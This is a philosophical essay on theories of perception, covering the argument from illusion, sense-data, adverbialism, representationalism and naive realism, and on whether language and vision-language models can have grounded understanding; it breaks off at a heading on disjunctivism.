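# Representational theories of perception and whether machines can have grounded understanding

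## The problem of perception and the terms needed to discuss it

The problem of perception is a long-standing philosophical question about how seeing, hearing and touching can put people in contact with the world. Most people assume that when they look at a table, they are aware of the table itself. Illusions and hallucinations challenge that assumption because they can seem just like ordinary experiences, even though nothing in the surroundings may match how things appear. Philosophers have responded with several rival theories of perception. According to the most popular one today, to perceive is to represent the world as being a certain way, accurately or inaccurately. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also speak of representation, so the same theories bear on whether a machine can understand what words and images are about.

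### Basic terms

A white wall under yellow light looks yellow. The philosopher A. D. Smith used this example, and much of the later discussion has kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005, revised by Tim Crane and Craig French in 2021) calls this kind of experience an illusion, because the viewer perceives a real object that appears other than it is. People can know that they are having an illusion while they have it, as an earlier edition of the entry points out. Under white light, the experience would be veridical, meaning that the viewer perceives a real object as it is.

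In a hallucination, a person seems to perceive an object but perceives no such object. The hallucinations that matter to the argument are tidier than the ones that drugs or illness bring on. They are possible cases in which someone has an experience that they could not tell, from the inside, from seeing a white wall, although they see no wall at all. (AI developers use the same word for a false statement that a system produces as if it were fact. "Fabricated output" is a better name for that, since it need not involve any experience.)

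The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like for the subject to have it. Looking at the white wall under the yellow lamp might have exactly the same phenomenal character as looking at a yellow wall in daylight.

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The content of a street map, for example, is how it represents the streets as being laid out, and its accuracy conditions are how the streets would have to be for the map to be right. If experiences are representations too, then the experience of the wall under the lamp has roughly the content that there is a yellow wall ahead. Its accuracy condition is that there is a yellow wall ahead, so the experience is inaccurate because the wall is white.

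The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that carries the content. The vehicle of a map is inked paper, and the vehicle of an experience is presumably a pattern of brain activity. Vehicle and content can have different properties, so brain activity that represents yellow does not have to be yellow. *A Theory of Sense-Data* (Lee, 2024) gives the example of an impressionist painting, which leaves many details of the scene open even though the paint has a precise position on the canvas.

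Two more terms describe stages in the causal route from the world to the mind. The distal object is the thing out in the world, here the wall, and the proximal stimulus is what reaches the sense organ, here the light on the retina. A white wall in yellow light and a yellow wall in white light can send nearly the same light to the eye, so the proximal stimulus alone does not determine the distal object's colour. A brain state, which comes later in the route, may not even determine whether an object is present. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* describes how a drug might cause the same kind of brain state that normally results from looking at an object, with no such object present.

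### The argument from illusion

The problem of perception challenges direct realism, the view that people can directly perceive ordinary objects that exist whether or not anyone perceives them. P. F. Strawson thought this view was already built into the way people talk. People asked to describe what they see will mention deer on the grass and the setting sun behind the elms, not patches of colour. Crane and French add that perceived objects seem present in a way that objects of thought do not. In midwinter a person can think of a churchyard as it looks in spring, but what they see when they look at it depends on how it is now.

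The argument from illusion is supposed to show that this contact never happens. In its usual form it has seven steps.

1. In an illusion, something appears to a person to have a quality, such as yellowness, which the ordinary object in front of them lacks.
2. Whenever something appears to a person to have such a quality, there is something of which the person is directly aware that does have it.
3. So in an illusion the person is not directly aware of the ordinary object.
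4. Illusions and veridical experiences are so continuous with each other that the same account must apply to both.
5. So in veridical experience, too, the person is not directly aware of the ordinary object.
6. If people are ever directly aware of ordinary objects, it is in veridical or illusory experience.
7. So nobody is ever directly aware of an ordinary object.

Paul Snowdon called steps 1 to 3 of the argument the base case, which concerns only illusions, and steps 4 to 7 the spreading step, which extends the result to everything else.

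Step 2, which Howard Robinson called the Phenomenal Principle, is the most disputed premise. C. D. Broad accepted it because he thought appearances need explaining. A round penny seen from an angle looks elliptical, and Broad found it hard to understand why it should look elliptical rather than some other shape if nothing elliptical was before the mind. H. H. Price thought the principle needed no support. Opponents call it a fallacy because "the wall looks yellow" does not imply "there is something yellow that I am aware of". Its defenders answer that they meant it as a fact about experience, which anyone can notice by attending to their own experience, and not as a point of logic or grammar. Crane and French conclude that the two sides disagree about what experience is, and that analyzing the word "appears" will not settle the matter.

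Step 4 has more immediate appeal. If a dial slowly shifts the lamp from white to yellow, the experience changes by degrees. It would be strange if at some point we stopped being aware of the wall and became aware of something else instead.

French and Walters, in *The Invalidity of the Argument from Illusion*, object to the base case without disputing the Phenomenal Principle. If the principle is true, someone looking at the white wall is directly aware of something yellow. The wall is not yellow, so by Leibniz's Law, which says that identical things share all their properties, the yellow thing is not the wall. But the premises do not rule out that the person is also aware of the wall, just as someone looking over a field can be aware of both a lake and a bird. To reach step 3, the argument needs what French and Walters call the Exclusion Assumption: if in an illusion a person is directly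 aware of a yellow thing distinct from the wall, they are not also directly aware of the wall.

French and Walters support this by comparing the case with a white wall behind a sheet of yellow film, where a person sees the film and also sees the wall through it. An obvious objection is that the wall under the lamp seems to be one opaque yellow thing, and nobody can see a wall through something opaque. They reply that the wall behind the film can also look like one opaque yellow thing. In that case the film and wall together are opaque and yellow, and people who see a whole often see some of its parts. French and Walters describe this possibility to show that the premises allow it, and that anyone who wants to exclude it needs an argument. They do not believe that it is what happens under the lamp.

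They also consider a different repair, strengthening the Phenomenal Principle so that it runs in both directions. A person would then be directly aware of a white thing only if something appeared white to them, and since nothing does, they would not be directly aware of the wall. But the stronger principle also implies, implausibly, that nobody can directly see a square box whose corners are hidden, because nothing then appears square.

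Gu (2020), in *The Argument from Illusion and the Uniqueness Assumption*, credits Snowdon with identifying the gap in 1992 but has doubts about the film. Whether something is transparent depends on whether light passes through its material, so it makes little sense to call an immaterial yellow item transparent or opaque. Gu's own argument for the same conclusion starts from qualities that an illusion doesn't change. Green light makes a red tomato look black but doesn't change its apparent shape, so a person might be aware of some inner item's colour and of the tomato's shape. Smith had argued that the illusion "infects" the rest of the experience, because the shape one sees is the shape of something black, and the tomato is not black. Gu replies that this assumes the shape belongs to the black item, which is the point in dispute.

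Gu's answer seems right, and it seriously weakens the argument from illusion. Even if we grant the argument's most doubtful premise, it does not show that people fail to see the wall. The spreading step, which extends the conclusion about illusions to all perception, then has little to extend. French and Walters add that it would be very odd to say that people stop seeing a wall when someone turns on a yellow light.

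### The argument from hallucination

A shorter argument avoids these difficulties.

1. In a hallucination, a person is not directly aware of an ordinary object.
2. The same account must apply to veridical experiences as applies to hallucinations.
3. So nobody is ever directly aware of an ordinary object.

The base case here follows from what a hallucination is, so it needs neither the Phenomenal Principle nor the Exclusion Assumption. The argument's success therefore depends on the spreading step, which relies on the Common Kind Claim: a veridical experience, an illusion and a hallucination that are all experiences as of a white wall are fundamentally the same kind of event. They may have different causes, but on this claim the cause is not part of the experience itself. Whatever makes up the veridical experience must then be available in the hallucination too. Since the wall is not available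 in the hallucination, it cannot be part of what makes up the veridical experience.

The main support for the Common Kind Claim is that the subject cannot tell the experiences apart. The possibility that the same brain state could have a different distal cause also supports the claim, but neither consideration proves it. French and Walters accept that illusions and veridical experiences belong together, since a person perceives the same wall in both, but they see no such continuity between perceiving a wall and perceiving nothing. They also find the demand for "the same account" ambiguous. Two experiences might have the same account in the sense that each relates a person to something, even if one relates the person to a wall and the other to an inner item.

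Still, many philosophers find the Common Kind Claim hard to give up, and the main theories of perception differ largely in how they treat it. Naive realists deny it and keep the wall as part of the veridical experience. Defenders of the representational theory of perception, also called intentionalism, accept it and say that the experiences share a content. Defenders of two older replies also accept it.

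### Sense-datum theory

Bertrand Russell gave the classic introduction to sense-data in *Appearance and Reality*, the first chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He considers a table that everyone would call brown and rectangular. Parts of it look white where they reflect the light, the pattern of colours shifts as he moves, and from almost every position its corners look like two acute and two obtuse angles. People learn from experience to construct the real shape from these changing ones, and they do it so unreflectively that they believe they see it. Russell concludes that people infer the real table, if there is one, from sense-data, the things they know immediately, such as colours, smells and degrees of hardness. He reserves the word "sensation" for the awareness of sense-data, such as the awareness of a patch of brown.

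The resulting theory takes the Phenomenal Principle literally. Under the yellow lamp, a person is directly aware of a sense-datum that really is yellow. The matching hallucination also involves a yellow sense-datum, which explains why the two experiences are alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), the early theorists mostly agreed that sense-data have the properties they appear to have, that those properties are fully determinate, that each sense-datum is private to one person, and that this person knows its properties with certainty. Most of these theorists did not regard sense-data as mental. Russell at first thought they were a third kind of thing, distinct from both physical objects and states of mind. It became usual to treat them as existing in the mind and depending on it only later in the twentieth century.

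Most sense-datum theorists think that people do perceive walls and tables, but only indirectly, somewhat as people watch a football match on a screen. Critics object that sense-data would then form a veil between people and the world. If people directly perceive only sense-data, they argue, it is unclear what justifies the belief that anything exists beyond them.

One reply is that a medium need not be a barrier, since people use words to talk about things without being cut off from those things. Another is that direct realists are hardly better off. They too admit that things are not always as they appear, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* observes that a sceptic can exploit this just as well. These replies do much to weaken the charge as it applies to justified belief, but they do less to explain how a thought can be about the wall and not just the sense-datum.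 Lee answers that a visitor to a gallery of presidents can point at a portrait of Biden, say "that guy", and refer to Biden without ever having met him. That is true, but it works because the portrait is already a portrait of Biden. Lee deliberately takes no position on what gives a sense-datum its content, so the example does not explain how a sense-datum comes to represent the wall.

The most damaging objection to sense-data came from physicalism, the view that everything is physical. When somebody looks at a yellow cup, nothing in their brain turns yellow, so a yellow sense-datum would seem to be non-physical. It is then hard to see how it could cause an arm to reach for the cup without interfering with the chain of physical causes. A smaller puzzle is that a speckled hen looks to have many speckles but no definite number. A sense-datum has all the properties it appears to have, so it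 would seem to need an indefinite number of speckles.

Lee's own theory avoids both by changing what sense-data are. He identifies them with brain states as their owner experiences them, and he gives them special qualities in place of ordinary yellowness. People perceive ordinary walls and cups, and sense-data are the vehicles by which they do so. The content of an experience may then leave the number of speckles open, as the impressionist painting does, even though the vehicle is as definite as any other brain state. This theory is more credible than Russell's, but Lee makes it so by dropping much of what made the older theory distinctive, and he expects some readers to deny that his is a sense-datum theory.

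Lee took up sense-datum theory, which already had few supporters. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,323 of them answered the question on perceptual experience, of whom 5% supported sense-datum theory and 39% supported the representational theory. The representational theory therefore had the most support but not a majority, and a third of those who answered chose something other than the four theories offered.

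### Adverbialism

C. J. Ducasse and Roderick Chisholm tried to keep the Common Kind Claim without inner objects. On their view, known as adverbialism, it is a mistake to treat an experience of yellow as an awareness of some yellow thing. Many English nouns mislead in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that David Beckham "has a beautiful free kick", which means that he takes free kicks beautifully, not that he owns a kick. Likewise, a person who looks at the wall under the lamp senses "yellowly", and so does somebody who hallucinates a yellow wall. Adverbialism therefore requires only people, their experiences and the ways in which they have them.

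Adverbialists therefore reject the Phenomenal Principle, and with it the argument from illusion. The best-known objection to adverbialism is the many-property problem, from Frank Jackson's *On the Adverbial Analysis of Visual Experience* (1975). Suppose Mary sees a red square beside a green circle. An adverbialist might say that she senses redly and squarely and greenly and circularly. But the order of items joined by "and" makes no difference, so the same description fits an experience of a green square beside a red circle, even though Mary could tell the two scenes apart at a glance.

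The natural remedy is to fuse the adverbs, so that Mary senses "red-square-ly" and "green-circle-ly". This distinguishes the scenes, but the theory should also explain why anyone who experiences a red square experiences something red. If "red-square-ly" names a single, simple way of sensing, then "red" is no more a meaningful part of it than "cat" is of "cattle", and nothing about redness follows. D'Ambrosio, in *The Many-Property Problem is Your Problem, Too*, calls the failure to distinguish the scenes the "expressive problem" and the failure to license the inference the "inferential problem". Adverbialists who solve one seem to face the other.

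Adverbialists can insist that sensing red-square-ly entails sensing redly, as a brute fact. That sounds like an evasion, but their rivals may need something similar. In *The Significance of the Many Property Problem*, Crane and Grzankowski apply the case to the representational theory. On that theory, the content of Mary's experience would be that there is something x and something y, where x is red and square and y is green and circular. The variables keep each colour with its shape, and "something is red" follows by ordinary logic. But "something is red and 2 + 2 = 4" also follows, and that is not part of what Mary sees. Defenders of the theory must therefore say that only some consequences of a content show up in experience, and they have no independent explanation of which ones do. Crane and Grzankowski find versions of the same problem in naive realism and sense-datum theory.

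D'Ambrosio is more hopeful. He points out that whether an adjective can be dropped depends on the verb. Someone who seeks a book by Quine seeks a book, but someone who lacks a comfortable pillow may not lack a pillow. Adverbialists need a rule that treats "senses" like "seeks", and they can adopt one as easily as anyone else. Gow (2023), in *Beyond adverbialism*, thinks that such replies have focused too much on the odd vocabulary, and that the problem returns when one asks about the experiences themselves. The many-property problem is still a weaker reason to reject adverbialism than its reputation suggests.

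Another, more serious objection to adverbialism is that experiences seem to be *of* things, while a way of sensing does not seem to be of anything. Adverbialists could say that sensing whitely is an experience of snow when snow causes it in the right way. Panayot Butchvarov replied that carbon monoxide can cause a headache, but the headache is not an awareness of carbon monoxide. A causal link between an inner state and a thing in the world is evidently not enough to make the state about that thing. The same difficulty arises for machines, whose inner states also have causes in the world, though often indirect ones.

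### How language models and vision-language models work

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, which its developers train to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The network then recalculates these vectors layer by layer, using earlier tokens to update the vectors of later ones. The vector for "bank" is therefore different after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the final vector to calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

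During training, the text already contains the next token. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give that token a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people, other models or automatic checks score the answers it produces, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

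A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. In a common design, it divides an image into small square patches and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector. Further trained layers convert these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the vectors for words. The model can then answer a question about a photograph by predicting tokens, as a text-only language model does.

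The vectors are candidates for vehicles, but we cannot tell from this description whether they carry content about the world, or what that content is. A language model's proximal input is a string of tokens, and a vision-language model's also includes an array of pixel values. The wall is as distal for these models as it is for an eye, and when the input is text, there is usually a human writer between the wall and the model.

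### Grounded understanding

Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. As a working definition, a system has grounded understanding if it has referentially grounded states that guide it to use words correctly, even when conditions change. This definition does not include phenomenal character, so it leaves open whether understanding requires consciousness.

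The clause about changing conditions matters because a system can reach the right answer in more than one way. Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph of the white wall under the yellow lamp and answers that the wall is white. It may have an internal state that stands for the wall's colour and stays the same as the lighting varies, or it may have barely used the photograph and answered "white" because the captions it trained on mostly called walls white. Testing the model on a yellow wall under a white lamp would help to distinguish these explanations.

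When someone tells a household robot to fetch the white cup, they mean a particular cup, and when someone reads a model's report of what it has done, they take the report to be about real events. The question is whether language models, vision-language models and robots represent the world well enough to interpret such instructions and their own outputs reliably.

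## The representational theory of perception

The representational theory of perception combines two claims. The first is that perceptual experiences have content, and so can be accurate or inaccurate. Siegel calls this the content view in *The Contents of Visual Experience* (2010). The second, which we can call the character claim, is that the content of an experience explains its phenomenal character. For example, a wall under a yellow lamp looks yellow to someone because their experience represents it as yellow. Philosophers can accept the content view and reject the character claim, and this difference matters a great deal for machines.

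### Replies to the two arguments

Defenders of the representational theory reject the Phenomenal Principle, on which the argument from illusion depends. They deny that something yellow must exist whenever something appears yellow, because people can represent things that do not exist, as when they think about Pegasus. G. E. M. Anscombe argued in 1965 that talk of perception follows the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Vladimir, who has an experience as of a pink elephant in the room. It does not follow that there is an elephant he is experiencing. Likewise, the experience of the white wall under the lamp represents the wall as yellow, and no second, yellow object has to exist.

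The argument from hallucination is harder to escape. Defenders of the theory accept both of the argument's premises, so they have to accept the conclusion that nobody is ever directly aware of an ordinary object. They can still dispute how bad this is. They concede that nobody is directly aware of a wall if that requires an experience that has the wall as a part, but they offer another account of what it takes to perceive a wall directly. The person's experience must represent the wall without relying on an inner stand-in, and the wall must cause the experience in the right way. The last condition excludes flukes, such as a white wall that falls on someone's head and makes them hallucinate a white wall.

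Adverbialists have also appealed to the cause of an experience to explain what it is an experience of, and Butchvarov objected that a headache is not an awareness of whatever caused it. The representational theory avoids this objection because the content makes the experience an experience as of a wall. The cause only determines whether the person is seeing a real one. But the theory concedes that someone looking at a wall could have had the same experience with no wall there. Naive realists think this gives up the contact with the world that people ordinarily take themselves to have.

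On the representational theory, a person who sees a wall perceives the wall, not the representation of it. The person does not look at the brain activity that carries the content, just as someone who believes that it is Tuesday does not look at the belief. The theory is easy to confuse with sense-datum theory, an older view on which people perceive walls by perceiving inner pictures of them.

D. M. Armstrong (1968) and George Pitcher (1970) held a closely related theory, on which to perceive is to acquire beliefs. Beliefs can be false, so this would explain how someone can have an experience of something yellow when nothing yellow is there. The usual counterexample is the Müller-Lyer illusion, a drawing of two equally long lines, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with the arrowheads reversed. The lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. If perceiving were believing,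 this person would believe both that the lines are equal and that they are not, yet the person is not confused. Armstrong responded by calling perception a "potential belief", which gives up much of the original idea. Defenders of the representational theory can instead treat experience as a state of its own kind, which presents the world as being some way whether or not the person believes it.

### Whether experiences have content

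One argument for the content view is that experiences can be accurate or inaccurate, so they have accuracy conditions and therefore content. Siegel thinks this is too quick, because some accuracy conditions carry no information about the world. Every accurate experience meets the condition of being accurate, just as every blue thing meets the condition of being blue, but that condition is the same for all experiences. For Siegel, contents are accuracy conditions that an experience conveys to the person who has it. An experience can do this by making certain beliefs natural, as when someone sees a banana and comes to believe it is yellow. It can also guide action, as when a person reaching for a doorknob adjusts their grip to its shape without thinking. Sometimes the person can also recognize the content through introspection.

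Her own argument, the argument from appearing, starts from the way things look.

1. Every visual experience presents some cluster of properties as being instantiated, which means that something has them.
2. If an experience presents a cluster of properties in this way, then things are as it presents them only if something has those properties.
3. In that case, the experience has accuracy conditions, conveyed to the subject, which the world meets only if something has those properties.
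4. If an experience has necessary conditions of this kind, it also has a full set of conditions, likewise conveyed, which the world meets exactly when the experience is accurate.
5. So every visual experience has content.

The argument depends mainly on step 1. Siegel supports it by pointing out that nobody sees a cube as an object without properties. It seems to have a colour, a location and some surfaces facing the viewer. The experience also presents these properties in a way that hope does not. When someone sees a red cube, it seems to them that there is one in front of them, whereas a person with closed eyes can hope that there is one without it seeming so.

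Siegel wants the argument to persuade naive realists too. Many of them say that objects and their properties are parts of an experience, so it is hard to see how they could object to step 1. The conclusion is also fairly modest, since it does not imply that an experience fundamentally consists in an attitude to a proposition, a claim Siegel calls the Strong Content View.

Charles Travis argued in *The Silence of the Senses* (2004) that an object's look does not fix a single content, meaning a single way the object must be in order to be the way it looks. A lemon looks like a lemon, but it also looks like a lemon-shaped bar of soap and a small football disguised as a lemon. It cannot be all of these at once, and choosing one seems arbitrary.

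Siegel replies that Travis is talking about public looks. The lemon looks lemony whoever sees it, so this look is part of the scene and cannot settle how the scene appears to a particular person. *In Defense of Perceptual Content* (Schellenberg 2017) uses a distinction from Roderick Chisholm. Someone who says that a thing looks like a lemon is comparing it with typical lemons, while someone who says "that shade of yellow" is picking out an appearance without comparing it with anything. Schellenberg argues that comparisons depend on there being noncomparative appearances of this sort. At any moment a thing looks one specific way in the noncomparative sense, even if many descriptions fit it. She adds that different representations of the same thing can all be accurate. For example, measurements of Norway's jagged coastline give different lengths depending on how detailed they are, and each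 can be right relative to its method.

These replies deal with the soap example, because an experience could represent something as yellow, rough and lemon-shaped and leave open whether it is a fruit. But Travis (2012), in *Siegel's Contents*, makes a more basic objection, which he takes from Gottlob Frege. People see particular things and events, such as John walking past in brogues. To represent that John is walking is to bring this event under something general, which would have fitted equally well if he had been wearing flip-flops. Travis thinks that only thought does this. Seeing puts John in view, and the viewer has to recognise that he is walking.

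Travis treats illusions in the same way. In one of Siegel's examples, a fish in a bowl looks to be to the right of where it is. Travis answers that this is exactly how a fish in that position looks through that bowl, so nothing in the experience itself has to be false. Any mistake lies in what the viewer concludes.

Wilson (2022), in *Does Property-Perception Entail the Content View?*, finds an equivocation on "property" in step 1 of Siegel's argument. The word could mean a type, such as redness, which many things share, or an instance, such as the redness of this tomato. If experiences present types, they already classify what a person sees, so step 1 assumes what Siegel set out to prove. If they present instances, naive realists can accept step 1, but the rest of the argument no longer works. The same instance of redness is also an instance of vermilion and of a more exact shade, and seeing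 it does not determine which of these the experience presents it as. Similarly, a cat might see a triangle merely as some lines. Wilson allows that an experience of instances is accurate if and only if it presents particular instances, but this condition does not attribute any type of property to anything. Hallucinations cause a further problem, since they have no instances to present.

Wilson is right that the argument from appearing should not persuade a naive realist who thinks that seeing involves no classifying. This removes one argument for the content view but does not show that the view is false. Schellenberg argues for the view from what perceivers do. To see a white cup, a person has to discriminate it from its surroundings and single it out, which takes capacities such as the ability to tell white from other colours. People can use the same capacity on many occasions, and it can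 fail, as it does in a hallucination, where there is nothing white to single out. Using these capacities therefore puts a person in a state that is repeatable and can be accurate or inaccurate, and Schellenberg takes these to be key features of representation. She wants to establish more than that we can describe experiences in sentences, since we can also describe a painting without the painting having the content of our description.

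The weak point in this argument is the move from failure to inaccuracy. A fishing net that comes up empty has failed, but it is not inaccurate about the sea. Schellenberg needs to explain why a failed attempt to single out something white is a misrepresentation, and that explanation has to come from an account of what gives inner states their content.

A better reason to accept the content view is that it explains a lot. For example, people who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal judge them correctly, yet the lines still look unequal to them. Travis can say that equal lines with these arrowheads simply look the way unequal lines do. But this similarity exists only for viewers with a certain kind of visual system, so something about the viewer still has to explain it. A state that represents the lines as unequal is an obvious candidate.

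### Whether content determines what experience is like

The best-known argument for the character claim starts from the observation that experience is transparent. In Gilbert Harman's example, Eloise looks at a tree and notices the green of the leaves and the brown of the trunk. If she tries to attend to her experience instead, she finds the same qualities, and they still seem to belong to the tree. Bourget and Mendelovici (2013), in *Tracking representationalism*, explain how Michael Tye combined this with the observation that changing the colour an experience of a tomato represents also changes what the experience is like. Frank Jackson made the converse point that a change in what an experience is like brings a change in what it represents. Tye concludes that phenomenal character is best explained as a kind of content.

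Some philosophers, including Amy Kind and Brian Loar, deny the observation and think that people can, with some effort, notice qualities of their experiences. Even if Harman is right, naive realists can say that Eloise finds the green on the tree because that is where it is. The character claim has a clearer advantage when there is no object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) describes Bertie, who sees a green after-image when a flash bulb goes off, although nothing in the room or in his head is green. Defenders of the character claim can explain this without a non-physical sense-datum by saying that Bertie's experience misrepresents the room as containing a green blob.

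However, a person can represent red without experiencing it, for example by sending the word in Morse code, so most defenders say that an experience represents its content in a special manner. Fred Dretske, Tye and William Lycan explain both the content and the manner in physical terms. On their view, which Bourget and Mendelovici call tracking representationalism, a state represents red because it tracks red. Dretske says that evolution gave the state the function of indicating red. Tye says that in optimal conditions the state would occur if and only if red were present, and would occur because red was present. Like Dretske, Lycan prefers an evolutionary account, but he thinks that each sense has its own manner of representing, so content fixes phenomenal character only within a single sense. If any of these versions succeeds, it explains consciousness in physical terms.

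One objection concerns blurred vision. When people take off their glasses, their vision blurs, but they do not usually think that the objects around them have become fuzzy. The phenomenal character of their experience seems to change while its content stays the same. Dretske replies that the experience does represent fuzzy objects, and Tye argues that it leaves the objects' outlines indeterminate. Bourget and Mendelovici point out that a blurry experience always leaves out some detail, so its content differs from that of a sharp one. This difference seems enough to answer the objection.

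Inverted spectra are more troublesome. Suppose that red things have always looked to Invert the way green things look to Nonvert, and vice versa. Both track colours equally well, so when they look at a tomato, their experiences represent the same colour but feel different. David Chalmers responds that experiences also have a second kind of content, which represents a colour roughly as "the property that normally causes this kind of experience in me". This keeps a connection between content and phenomenal character. But it describes the colour in terms of the experience, so it is of little use for explaining experience in terms of tracking.

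In Ned Block's related Inverted Earth case, all the colours on another planet are swapped, so ripe tomatoes are green. Someone moves you there in your sleep and puts a device in your optic nerve that swaps the colours back, so you notice no difference. After enough time, the state that used to track red will track green, and many tracking theories then implausibly predict that tomatoes will come to look green to you. Dretske can avoid this prediction because on his account the state keeps the function it got from evolution on Earth. But his account has trouble with a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you that lightning creates in a swamp. On his account, the duplicate would have no experiences, because without an evolutionary history its states have no functions and so represent nothing.

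The hardest objection to answer is that experienced qualities do not seem to match physical properties. An experience of red plausibly tracks something like a surface's disposition to reflect light with a wavelength of about 650 nanometres, but what it is like to see red seems nothing like that disposition. Defenders of tracking theories reply that this one property seems like two because people represent it in two ways, but Bourget and Mendelovici doubt that this reply will work.

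Berger responds differently to such problems in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism* (2018), keeping the character claim but giving up the assumption that each perceptual state gets its content separately. When telling colours apart, people treat red as more similar to orange than to green, and psychologists can chart such similarities in a "quality space". Berger proposes that a state represents red because its place among a person's other colour states corresponds to the place of red in that space. This accounts for the similarities between colour experiences, though it is less clear that it explains why seeing red feels like anything.

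### Papineau's denial and Mendelovici's reply

David Papineau rejects the character claim altogether. In *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), he argues that conscious experiences are intrinsic states of people and represent things only contingently, just as the same marks on paper could have meant something else. Mendelovici (2023) sets out Papineau's main argument in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*. Having a particular conscious experience is a concrete fact about a person, with causes and effects. Representing a content is a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, and Papineau thinks such facts have no causes or effects. He concludes that having the experience cannot be the same as representing the content.

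Papineau thinks that experiences can be true or false. They correlate with conditions in the surroundings, and an experience is true when the condition it correlates with holds. The behaviour that the experience leads to helps determine which correlation counts.

Mendelovici accepts much of this picture but distinguishes two meanings of "representation". Papineau uses the word to mean having truth conditions. It can also mean that there is something a person thinks, sees or wants, as when someone experiences a fluffy brown and white dog. What they experience in this sense makes up how things seem to them. Papineau allows that experience is organised into "quasi-objects" with "quasi-properties", and Mendelovici argues that these are already contents in the second sense. An experience is then true only if the world conforms to these contents.

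A simple case supports her. Suppose that someone's experiences as of red squares correlated with green circles. On a purely correlational account, such an experience would be true whenever there was a green circle ahead, which is strange because the world would be nothing like the way it seemed. But the case depends on there being a way things seem to the person, so it leaves open whether states without phenomenal character can get truth conditions from their correlations and their effects on behaviour. Whether content ultimately needs consciousness is a further question.

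### Nonconceptual content and the PANIC condition

A person needs the concept of a churchyard to believe that a churchyard is covered in snow. A toddler who lacks the concept can still see the churchyard, and it may look much the same to them as to someone who has it. Philosophers call the content of a state nonconceptual if someone can be in that state without the concepts needed to believe the same thing. For example, a shopper comparing paint samples might see that two whites differ but be unable to pick out either of them the next day. Some of Tye's remarks suggest that this ability to pick out a property again is what separates conceptual from nonconceptual content. Dretske instead counts content as nonconceptual when innate representations carry it.

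John McDowell and Bill Brewer deny that experiences have nonconceptual content. Concepts also seem to affect what seeing is like in some cases. For example, the duck-rabbit drawing looks different to someone who sees it as a duck than to someone who sees it as a rabbit.

Tye identifies phenomenal character with poised, abstract, nonconceptual intentional content, or PANIC. A state's intentional content is what it represents. The content is abstract if it includes no particular object, so seeing a white wall, seeing another wall exactly like it and hallucinating one can all have the same content. It is poised if it is available to affect beliefs and desires directly. If Tye is right, anything that has a state with content of this kind has an experience.

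Suppose a vision-language model receives a photograph of the white wall under the yellow lamp. Its image encoding is the set of vectors it computes from patches of the photograph. To have intentional content, the encoding must represent something about the wall, such as its colour, and not just record pixel values. On Tye's account, some state of the model would have to occur in optimal conditions if and only if there was a white wall, and because there was one. Evolution gives us some idea of which conditions are optimal for an eye, but for a model we would have to look to its training or its developers' purposes.

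The abstractness condition is easy to satisfy. Two identical photographs of different walls produce the same vectors, so nothing in the encoding singles out either wall.

The encoding would have nonconceptual content if it represented differences that the model has no concepts for, such as the difference between two close shades of white. This is quite possible, because vectors can vary very finely. Dretske's version is harder to apply because training sets a network's weights, so nothing it has learned is innate in the usual sense. If developers train an image encoder first and then leave it fixed, one could compare it to an innate visual system, but it is not obvious how far the comparison holds.

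Poise is the most demanding part. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal states. If a probe can read the wall's colour off the image encoding, the encoding contains that information, but the layers that produce the answer may not use it. To find out, researchers would have to change that information and check whether the answer changes. Even if it did, this would show only that the encoding can affect what the model says. Tye requires an effect on beliefs and desires, and it is controversial whether models have any.

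A model could therefore meet a loose version of the condition and fail a strict one. Even meeting the strict version might not be enough for conscious experience. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but often guess correctly what is there. Block takes such cases to suggest that a state can be poised and nonconceptual without being conscious. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a creature that has all the tracking states the theory requires but no experience.

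### Content without the character claim

Siegel states the content view as a view about experiences, so it does not automatically apply to a system that may have none. But people seem to have some perceptual representations that are not conscious. Berger cites blindsight and masked priming, in which a stimulus seen too briefly to notice affects a person's later responses. If these states represent the world, then a state can have accuracy conditions without having phenomenal character.

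Two of the ways Siegel thinks experiences convey their content have counterparts in machines. An image encoding can influence the text a model produces, much as an experience makes certain beliefs natural, and it can guide a robot's grip on a doorknob. A model could therefore misrepresent the white wall as yellow, whether or not it has conscious experience.

Travis's lemon example is harder to answer for machines. Siegel could appeal to how the lemon looks to a particular person, but nothing looks any way to a machine without experiences. If the machine's image encoding responds the same way to lemons and lemon-shaped soap, something else has to determine whether the encoding represents lemons, yellow things of a certain shape, or only a pattern of pixels.

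## Naive realism and knowing which object is meant

Naive realists hold that genuine perception is a direct relation to real objects, which are part of the experience itself. They deny that seeing a lemon consists in having an inner state that stands for lemons. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, compare an experience to a car crashing into a wall. The wall is part of the crash, so that crash could not have happened without it. Likewise, someone who sees a white wall could not have had that experience without a wall there, and the wall's whiteness partly determines what the experience is like.

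Naive realism matches how seeing seems to most people. It may also explain how people can think about one particular thing because, on this view, anyone who sees a cup is in contact with that cup. This matters for machines because people give them instructions such as "pick up that cup".

### Illusion, hallucination and disjunctivism

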